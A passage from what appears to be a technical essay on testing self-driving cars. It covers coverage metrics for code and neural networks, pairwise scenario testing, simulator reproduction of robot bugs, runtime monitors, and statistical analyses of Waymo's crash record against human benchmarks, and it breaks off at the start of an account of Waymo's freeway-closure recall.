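Coverage also doesn't depend on whether anyone checks the results. If the testers deleted the "correct command" column and accepted whatever the function returned, coverage would still be 100%.

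### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

Coverage could still be a useful sign of quality if test sets with higher coverage usually find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined this in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, using five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. They randomly drew 31,000 sets of 3 to 3,000 tests from the developers' own tests.

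To measure fault detection, they used *mutants*, copies of a program that each contain one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition. A test set detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it. They used Kendall's τ to correlate each set's coverage with the share of mutants it detected. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

Across test sets of all sizes, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was between 0.79 and 0.95. But a set of 1,000 tests usually has higher coverage than a set of 10, and it would find more faults anyway. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still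 informative.

Stricter criteria made little difference. The strictest one in the study, which the paper calls modified condition coverage, requires all 2ⁿ combinations of the n conditions in a decision. A decision with ten conditions needs 1,024 tests under this criterion, but can need as few as 11 under MC/DC. Yet modified condition coverage ranked the test sets in almost the same order as statement coverage did (τ = 0.92).

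Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage reveals neglected parts of a program, but that a coverage percentage is a poor target. They suggested that the aviation standard DO-178B, which requires full MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software, may increase costs without necessarily increasing quality. Their data don't fully support this suggestion, because their random test sets rarely reached very high coverage and so provide little evidence about software whose tests reach 100%.

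Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues against the method of holding the number of tests fixed. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or reach an untested branch, and the number of tests follows from that. If coverage leads a developer to write more tests, and those tests find more faults, then removing the effect of size also removes part of the effect of coverage.

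Fixing the size can also distort the statistics. In one of their examples, 23 of 6,068 tests detect a certain fault, and a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. Since nearly every set detects the fault, little variation remains for any measure to explain, and the usual correlation could not exceed about 0.56 even if the underlying relationship were perfect. This ceiling applies to studies of a single fault that each test set either finds or misses. It does not account for the results of Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of thousands of mutants that each test set detected.

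Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on 231 real faults in Java programs. For each fault, they built test sets by picking tests at random and keeping only those that increased coverage. On average, these sets were more likely to detect the fault than random sets of the same size. They were also at least as good as sets chosen to detect mutants, until no remaining test could increase coverage. After that, mutants were still useful for choosing more tests, and the best approach was to use coverage first and then mutants.

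The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Coverage helps a developer choose the next test, but the percentage is weak evidence of how many faults a finished set of tests would catch. Neither study involved a robot, and both measured faults in hand-written code.

### Coverage of neural networks

Statement coverage means little for a neural network, because almost any image makes the program run the same lines. What the network has learned is in its numerical weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. If N is the set of neurons, T the set of tests and t the threshold, then

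neuron coverage = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on test x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold t, the output a neuron must exceed to count as covered. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons. On one input, four neurons have outputs above 0 and one has an output above 0.75, so coverage is 67% when t is 0 and 17% when t is 0.75. Coverage also depends on the network. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits reached between 58% and 84% on three networks, while *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%. That paper also reports failures on unusual inputs that full neuron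 coverage had not exposed.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They altered the pixels in sets of 100 images with two standard attack algorithms, which search for small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They extended both algorithms to also activate more neurons. This produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles from a car's front camera. For each network, algorithm and threshold (there were four thresholds), they calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that caused an error.

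Of the 64 correlations, only 2 were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. For the two steering networks, none was higher than 0.30. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural, and a car will never encounter most unnatural images.

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. An algorithm that must also activate more neurons is optimized less for causing errors, and the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35% as Harel-Canada and colleagues gave coverage more weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence against generating tests by maximizing neuron coverage, but weaker evidence about whether coverage measured on ordinary road images is informative. The researchers do not call the measure useless, but they warn against making it the objective.

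*Surprise adequacy* measures how much a network's internal response to a test differs from its responses to the training data. A larger difference means a more surprising test, so the score is similar to those produced by the out-of-distribution detectors described earlier. The score has no upper limit, so it cannot be used directly as a percentage. Engineers instead choose a range of scores, divide it into intervals and calculate *surprise coverage*, the percentage of intervals that contain at least one test. If the range runs from 0 to 10 in ten equal intervals, tests with scores of 0.3, 0.8, 4.1 and 9.6 fill three of them, and surprise coverage is 30%.

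Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show what can go wrong without the division into intervals. They examined a newer criterion that measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so a larger test set gets a lower score. The criterion avoids this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In this example, the score is 100 if the first pair comes first and 62.5 if the second pair does. On real networks, shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10%.

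Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers evaluate such criteria. Most studies count only adversarial images as faults, meaning images altered to fool the network. A test set of only these images could expose many errors while covering little ordinary driving. Developers also cause faults, for instance by choosing bad training settings, and few studies check whether coverage helps find those.

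### Coverage of roads, weather and traffic

A carmaker can also measure coverage by driving situations rather than by the software's internals. *Scenario coverage* is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests include. Coverage of the operational design domain is, similarly, the share of that domain's conditions the tests cover.

To calculate it, engineers have to divide each condition into a few values. With three types of road, three kinds of weather and three levels of traffic, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. *Pairwise testing* requires only that every pair of values from two different conditions appears in at least one test. Nine tests are enough, one for each cell of this table:

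| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freeway** | Light traffic | Dense traffic | Stopped traffic |
| **City street** | Dense traffic | Stopped traffic | Light traffic |
| **Rural road** | Stopped traffic | Light traffic | Dense traffic |

Every road appears with every kind of weather, every row contains all three levels of traffic, and so does every column.

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. The next table assumes five values for each.

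| Number of conditions | All combinations | Tests needed for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 | 25 |
| 4 | 625 | 25 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 25 |

At one minute per test, all combinations of six conditions with five values each would take a single simulator almost 11 days, and the pairwise set would take 25 minutes. One way to build the pairwise set is to number each condition's values from 0 to 4. The first two conditions, a and b, take all 25 combinations, and the other four are a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, each reduced to its remainder after division by 5. The values of any two conditions then determine a and b, so every pair of values appears exactly once.

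The 25 tests contain 500 of the 2,500 possible combinations of three values, or 20%. The near miss in the lane-change example needed a lane closure, a fast van and a bus that hid the van, so a pairwise set would have included it only by chance. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 tests, which is still far fewer than the full 15,625.

Dividing conditions into values also hides differences in behaviour within each value. If two of the values are "short gap" and "long gap", a team can cover both with tests at 10 and 50 metres and still miss the fault in the braking function. The percentage is also based only on the conditions that somebody listed.

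Other road users add to the problem because they react. Simulated tests usually place one self-driving car among vehicles that follow a script or a simple model. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car avoids a scripted vehicle, but two self-driving cars given the same starting points and destinations collide because each keeps adjusting to the other.

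EVITA, a tool by Cavaleri and colleagues, measures how well tests cover a car's interactions with other vehicles, traffic lights and signs. It records an interaction when the car changes its planned path and one of these is the likely cause. It then places the interaction on a grid according to how far the end of the planned path moved forwards or backwards and to either side. A search algorithm looks for scenarios that fill more of the grid with as few cars as possible. The researchers tested EVITA with two driving systems, including Baidu's Apollo, and report that it produced more varied interactions than DoppelTest, the only comparable open-source tool they knew of.

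More varied interactions probably make dangerous ones more likely. But variety on this grid is a coverage measure, and the experience with neuron coverage is a reason to count the distinct faults found as well as the cells filled. A collision between two simulated cars also needs further analysis, since one of them may have behaved correctly.

### Robot bugs that a simulator can reproduce

Studies of real bugs suggest that, even with so many combinations, developers can find some of a robot's serious faults without testing it in the field.

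Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, studied ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software that runs on more than a million drones, model aircraft and other vehicles. They searched over 29,000 changes to its code and found 228 that fixed bugs in the software for copters, planes and ground rovers. They then worked out what it would take to trigger each bug. They had expected most of the bugs to be impractical to reproduce in a simulator.

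| What triggers or reveals the bug | Bugs, out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Specific physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind or a person throwing the plane | 22 |
| A particular configuration of the software | 81 |

The categories can overlap, but most bugs needed no special hardware, surroundings or timing. Some were very simple. For example, if an operator sent the command to arm a copter (enable its motors) when it was already armed, the operator could not arm it again after disarming it. Running the sequence "arm, arm, disarm, arm" in a simulator exposes this bug, but trying each command once does not.

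The bugs also show why simulated tests need a good test oracle. Only 6 of the 228 were likely to crash the program, whereas 205 changed how the vehicle behaved. A tester who watched only for program crashes would have missed nearly all of them.

Studies of other robots have had similar results. Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2017) examined 33 bugs in academic software for outdoor navigation and, as Timperley and colleagues report, found that a simulator with a crude model of the surroundings could reproduce many of them. *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, a summary by LAAS, the French laboratory behind that study, describes a follow-up in which Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues compared simulated and field tests of the farm robot Oz. The simulated tests revealed most of the software problems seen in the field, including the one behind the majority of failures, and also a problem that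 the field tests had missed, which the manufacturer confirmed. However, the simulator could produce failures that would not occur on a real farm.

These studies show that a simulator can reproduce many bugs, but reproducing a known bug is easier than finding it. Timperley and colleagues mention the ExoMars lander, which crashed in 2016 at a cost of about $350 million. Investigators later made a simulated lander crash too, but by then they knew which conditions to recreate. Similarly, testers can find the 81 ArduPilot bugs that depended on configuration only if they try the right settings. In the study of desktop and web software described earlier, field-intrinsic faults also escaped mostly because there were too many combinations to test.

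The ArduPilot figures probably overstate how useful a simulator is for testing a robotaxi. Developers are more likely to fix bugs they can reproduce, so the sample may leave out the bugs that are hardest to reproduce. The researchers also classified many bugs by reading the code changes, without running the faulty version. Most importantly, ArduPilot has a fairly simple control loop, and the study provides little evidence about neural networks that interpret camera images, for which differences between simulated and real images matter much more.

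Still, the results are a good reason to simulate first. Tests in a field or on a street are expensive, and it is wasteful to use one to discover that a robot cannot handle a repeated command.

### What each approach can tell an engineer

| | Coverage criterion | Runtime verification | Field-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The program or network, or a list of driving conditions | A precisely stated property and instrumentation | A chosen situation, a test oracle, and access to the production environment or data from it |
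| What it measures | How much of the code, network or list the tests exercised | Whether an observed run satisfies the property | Whether the system behaves correctly under real conditions or with real data |
| What it misses | Missing code, unlisted conditions and wrong outputs that nobody checks | Situations that do not arise, rules nobody wrote and events absent from the trace | Situations that the testers neither chose nor met |
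| Main risk | A team pursues the percentage and trusts it too much | False alarms, added delay, or a verdict that comes too late | The test disturbs the real system or causes a crash |

A coverage criterion can guide testing before release because it identifies specific gaps in the tests. If no simulated drive combines snow with a city street, an engineer can quickly add one. But coverage doesn't depend on the outcome of a test, so a drive that ends in a collision counts the same as one that ends safely.

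A monitor, by contrast, could detect the fault in the braking function that four tests with full coverage missed. It could check that the command is "brake" whenever an object in the lane is closer than the full stopping distance, including the half-second delay. A car approaching a stationary object at 15 metres per second has to pass through every gap between 26.25 and 18.75 metres, so the monitor would report a violation on the first such approach. The report would come half a second before the faulty function responds, and a fallback controller that acted immediately could still stop the car.

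However, the monitor can report the violation only when a car makes that approach, and it can't show which test would reveal the fault sooner. Caldas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which runtime verification gives precise information but covers a limited number of possible runs.

Field-based testing falls between the two. Testers choose the situation, as they do when filling a gap in coverage, and the real world supplies details that the list of conditions leaves out. But each test costs far more than a simulated one, so field tests are best used for questions that can't be answered well in simulation, such as how a dirty lens affects the detection of pedestrians.

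### Turning unfamiliar conditions into tests

The approaches work best together when testers use what a car meets in the field to update the list of conditions to test. Suppose a company has covered every pair of values for six conditions with the 25 tests described above. One of its robotaxis then reaches a street where a road crew has painted temporary yellow lane lines over the old white ones. The car follows the wrong lines, and a monitor reports that it has left its lane.

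Engineers look for this situation in their list of test conditions and find that the list doesn't include lane markings. They add lane markings as a seventh condition with five values: normal, faded, temporary, contradictory and absent. The number of pairs of values to cover rises from 375 to 525. Because all 25 existing tests used normal markings, they cover only 405 of these pairs, and coverage drops from 100% to 77%. The software and the tests haven't changed, and the old figure was higher only because it was calculated without lane markings.

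Twenty more tests bring coverage back to 100%. Each of the four new kinds of marking needs five tests, so that it appears once with each of the five values of every other condition. Engineers can use ex-vivo testing for the first of the twenty, basing it on the recording from the street, and build the rest in a simulator. The property whose violation raised the alarm can serve as the test oracle for all twenty.

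A large fleet records far more than anyone can turn into tests. One way to choose is to use surprise coverage, which favours recordings whose surprise scores fall into intervals that no test has filled. But the study of the driving model VAD showed that an unfamiliar image is not necessarily dangerous, so it seems wiser to start with recordings of rule violations, hard braking and takeovers by safety drivers, and then use surprise to find variety among the rest.

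Engineers can also use gaps in coverage to decide what to monitor. If no test combines snow with temporary markings, the company can exclude that combination from the operational design domain for now and have a monitor check whether a car is about to encounter it. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, include checks on the coverage of training and test data, runtime monitoring, and continued learning from real-world data.

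Engineers add a new condition to the list only if a person or a system reports it. If the robotaxi had followed the wrong lines without triggering an alarm, and the next lane had been empty, the engineers would have had no reason to look at the recording, and their coverage would still be 100%.

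## How much driving is needed to show that a system is safe

Engineers can also judge a fleet's safety by its crash record, regardless of what its tests covered. But fatal crashes are rare, so even a long record without one may be weak evidence that the fleet is safe.

### Miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn). To show with confidence C that its rate is below λ, a fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate λ would have only a 1 − C chance of doing the same:

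e^(−λn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C)/λ

The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. Dividing −ln(0.05), which is about 3.0, by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile gives about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

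By the same Poisson calculation, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles if the fleet has one death and about 578 million if it has two.

A fleet that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If its death rate were 20% lower than theirs, it would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 9% chance of no deaths.

### Showing an improvement

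To show that a fleet is better than human drivers, the difference in deaths has to be larger than chance would easily produce. Let H be the human rate and A the fleet's true improvement, so that its rate is (1 − A)H. Kalra and Paddock's formula is equivalent to

n = (1 − A)(1.645 + 0.842)² / (A²H)

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. With A = 0.2, the answer is about 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance the human rate would give 124 deaths and the fleet's rate 99. The difference of 25 is two and a half times the typical chance variation in the fleet's count, which is about 10 (the square root of 99). An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

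Common events take less driving because n is inversely proportional to the rate. Kalra and Paddock give these distances:

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human rate, with no events observed | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is lower, if the true improvement is 20% | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

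Large improvements also take fewer miles to detect. A fleet with an 80% lower death rate would need about 580 million miles, rather than billions, to show the improvement. This figure comes from an exact Poisson calculation because the formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few events.

These distances assume that the fleet and the human drivers face the same conditions. An engineer on a mailing list remarked that a million miles could be enough for crashes, and Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. Meeting that requirement is most of the work in a real comparison.

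### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Crashes fewer than the benchmark predicts |
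|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |

The last row corresponds to about 182 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts 1,023. If the benchmark is exact, a 95% Poisson interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries, the count is about 3, where the benchmark predicts about 58, and the interval is wider, about 85% to 99%.

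The estimate was much less certain when the fleet was small. An early version of a study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported an 85% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. That was about 3 crashes against an expected 20, so the same calculation gives an interval from 56% to 97%. Waymo's researchers first drew statistical conclusions about more serious crashes at 56.7 million miles, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025).

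The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the predicted 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, 48% fewer than the predicted 169.

### Building the human benchmark

The intervals account for chance in the number of crashes, but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of total traffic in the areas where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a comparison.

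The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

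Waymo then adjusts for location, because crowded city centres have more crashes per mile than quieter districts. For example, human drivers in a city might have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 elsewhere. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, the city average is 2.8. The benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre would be 4.8. If the fleet had 3 injury crashes per million miles, its rate would be slightly above the city average but 38% below that of humans driving in the same places.

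The regular comparison does not adjust for the time of day, because its traffic estimates are annual averages. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, added hourly traffic data and repeated the comparison over 127 million miles. Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that its cars do four times as large a share of their driving overnight as human drivers do. After matching both place and time, Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (95% interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

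Matching the benchmark to the hours when the robotaxi drives also brings in more drunk and tired drivers. This benchmark is appropriate for measuring the effect of replacing the average driver at 2 a.m. with a robotaxi, but it is less useful for comparing the robotaxi with a sober taxi driver.

### Crashes that nobody reports

Federal rules require Waymo to report even minor crashes, while many human drivers never report theirs to the police. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the injury benchmark accordingly. That figure comes from a national estimate that combines several sources and has no simple confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities.

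Without the correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, but the reduction is still about 74%, compared with 82% with the correction. The airbag benchmark, which has no such correction, also gives a reduction of 82%. The injury-crash benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be no better than human drivers on injury crashes.

### An independent comparison

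Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They read the written accounts of the robotaxi crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They classified 22% of the 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies as "yes" or "maybe", and counted both groups.

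Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). They had 81% fewer injury crashes. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, though this figure is based on only two crashes. Other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often, but the interval for that result includes zero.

The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, based on two crashes. The human rates that the two groups used for injury crashes help explain why San Francisco looks so different:

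| Area | Waymo's benchmark, per million miles | IIHS human rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 5.3 |

Waymo's correction for unreported crashes alone would produce a ratio of about 1.5, which accounts for the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, most of the remaining difference probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's method seems fairer for dense San Francisco, but it makes the local result depend heavily on the adjustment. Even the least favourable comparison, between Waymo's own count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS rate of 1.27, gives a 47% reduction.

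Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own analyses (Streetsblog USA, 2026). The agreement is valuable because the two groups handled unreported crashes differently, though both use Waymo's mileage figures and its crash reports to the government.

### Objections and replies

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so a crash has fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared how often crashes above a certain severity injured someone. The share was 28% for driverless cars overall, 44% for driverless cars with passengers, and 66% for human drivers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers. These shares don't measure crashes per mile, and cars with passengers may also drive at different times and on different routes from empty ones.

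Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The airbag figures are a good answer because they show a similar reduction and don't depend on occupancy. But the size of the injury reduction is still partly due to empty seats.

Another objection, from Teoh and colleagues, is that the average human driver is too low a standard. The human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo answers that it set out to measure the effect of replacing today's driving, and that nobody knows how many miles attentive, sober drivers cover. It also cites an insurance study of 25 million miles. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer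 injury claims.

The results also apply only to Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, found more crashes per mile for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's, though Waymo's had driven only about a million miles at the time and Cruise's had driven fewer.

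### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but this does not establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. The calculation assumes no deaths over that distance and uses a national death rate for all roads. Waymo reports fatal crashes only within a combined "serious injury or death" category, and says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

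The IIHS data allow a rough check. In the areas and years of that study, human drivers on roads other than freeways were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This counts vehicles in fatal crashes, not people killed.) At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's count would have to be zero or one to be significantly lower at 95% confidence. If Waymo's true rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have about a two-in-three chance of a count that low.

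The required distance also depends on the city. Waymo found that drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A fleet in Boston would therefore need to drive 8.4 times as many miles without a fatal crash as a fleet in Memphis to support the same claim about its safety relative to local drivers.

Simulation can provide some evidence sooner. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulator may not be realistic, and reconstructed crashes between human drivers cannot include fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

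### Old software and easier roads

The calculations so far treat every mile as evidence about the same system. But the cars now run different software than they did in 2022, and a change can remove old faults or introduce new ones. Waymo combines all versions because splitting the record by version would leave fewer crashes in each part and widen the intervals.

The fleet's growth reduces this problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 170.7 million miles driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through December 2025. By June 2026 their total was 262.7 million, so about 35% of the driving was done in the previous six months.

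It takes relatively little driving to show that a new version causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Over 5 million miles, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, while Waymo's cars would have between 3 and 4 at their average rate. Showing that a new version is no worse than the old one takes much more driving. If an update raised the injury crash rate by half, from 0.67 to 1.0 per million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 45 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That would take the whole fleet about three months at its early 2026 pace, and its combined record could look excellent throughout.

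A crash rate measured in easy conditions can also understate the rate in harder ones. Suppose a car has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on dry roads and 3 in snow. After 100 million dry miles, its record gives a precise estimate of 0.5. In a city where a fifth of the driving is in snow, the true rate is twice that, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0, and more dry miles would not have revealed the difference. Waymo notes that neither its own data nor its benchmark includes appreciable snow. Its results therefore support claims about the streets and weather in its record, and expansion elsewhere needs other evidence.

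### Combining miles with earlier evidence

The formula for miles without a death leaves out everything engineers learned before the car went on the road. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge in a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates, and updates these probabilities as the fleet drives. But the result can depend on details of the prior that nobody can justify. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a partial belief about the death rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits it.

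Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the car's death rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most p, which is higher. After n miles without a death, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. This makes the good possibilities as bad as the belief allows, and the bad possibilities as hard as possible to tell from good ones. The probability that the rate is at most p is then at least

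θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be p/10. The table shows how far the car must drive without a death for this probability to reach 95%.

| Belief, before driving, that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
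| 95% | 0 |

With a belief of 50%, the Bayesian method requires more miles than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The two mileages are not directly comparable, because Kalra and Paddock's 95% means that a fleet with the human death rate would fail the test 95% of the time, while the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this car meets the target.

The last row shows the danger of the method, because an assessor who is confident enough at the start needs no driving. This initial confidence has to come from evidence such as proofs, simulations, tests and the record of earlier software. Miles driven with earlier software can support it without counting in full as miles for the new version. But nobody can measure whether 90% is the right starting confidence, and lowering it to 80% more than doubles the required distance.

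A single death sharply lowers the guaranteed probability. Suppose the assessor starts at 90% and also believes that the car's death rate is at least a hundredth of the human rate. If one death occurs in the first 76 million miles, the guaranteed probability after that distance is about 17% instead of 95%. Without the lower limit on the death rate, it would be zero, because the least favourable prior could put the entire 90% on a death rate of zero, which the death would rule out.

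### Near misses, hard braking and disengagements

Companies cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles to discover that a car is dangerous, so they look for more frequent events that might predict serious crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of low-severity events. Waymo uses those rates to track improvement.

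An early signal is useful only if it tracks the risk of serious crashes. The evidence from minor crashes is mixed. In the 2020 data, Waymo's software rear-ended another vehicle only once, in a simulation, after that vehicle cut in and braked. The later IIHS study found that Waymo's driverless vehicles were also good at avoiding rear-ending others, so the early data were informative about this type of crash.

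Minor crashes are a poor guide to the size of the improvement. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes but 81% fewer injury crashes, and the reduction Waymo reports rises to 95% for serious injuries. In many minor crashes, the robotaxi also did little. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 crashes and found that the automated vehicle was stationary beforehand in 58%, and they considered only 14% of those serious enough that someone might have called the police. A rise in such crashes could mean that the cars stop in awkward places or that they spend more time in dense traffic.

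Near misses are closer to actual crashes, but their number depends on how they are defined. Counting every gap under two seconds, for example, will include many harmless merges. Some near misses may also go unrecorded, such as when a car never detects the pedestrian it almost hits. Human drivers who often have near misses and brake hard tend to crash more, but this need not hold for software, which makes different mistakes.

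The number of hard stops can be a misleading measure of safety. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking, described earlier, would probably have lowered that number while making the car more dangerous in a real emergency. To interpret a hard stop, engineers need to know whether there was a hazard, whether the car could have braked earlier, and how hard the vehicle behind had to brake.

The number of disengagements, or takeovers, depends on the operator as well as the car. A cautious operator takes over more often, and a company can reduce the count by telling its operators to wait longer. Kalra and Paddock describe a better practice, in which developers work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed without the takeover. This separates dangerous takeovers from harmless ones, but it relies on simulating what the car and other road users would have done next. Fully driverless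 cars have no operator on board, so the company can no longer use this measure when it most needs to know whether its earlier figures were reliable.

A company can test any of these signals by checking whether the signal's rate in each city or software version predicts later injury crashes. With only five cities, a strong correlation could easily arise by chance. Comparing software versions would give more data, but each version needs tens of millions of miles before its crash rate is precise enough to compare.

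## From field incidents to recalls and reporting rules

When a released car breaks a rule, someone has to notice, find the cause, change the system and check that the change worked. Waymo went through these steps repeatedly in 2026 because its robotaxis kept driving into closed freeway lanes. Its recall filings include dates for these events, but the account is incomplete.

### Thirteen entries in five weeks

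Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The first case in its filings of a car entering a closed road occurred on 11 April 2026, when a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. The next day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings about the incidents, according to Waymo's defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of and response to closures.

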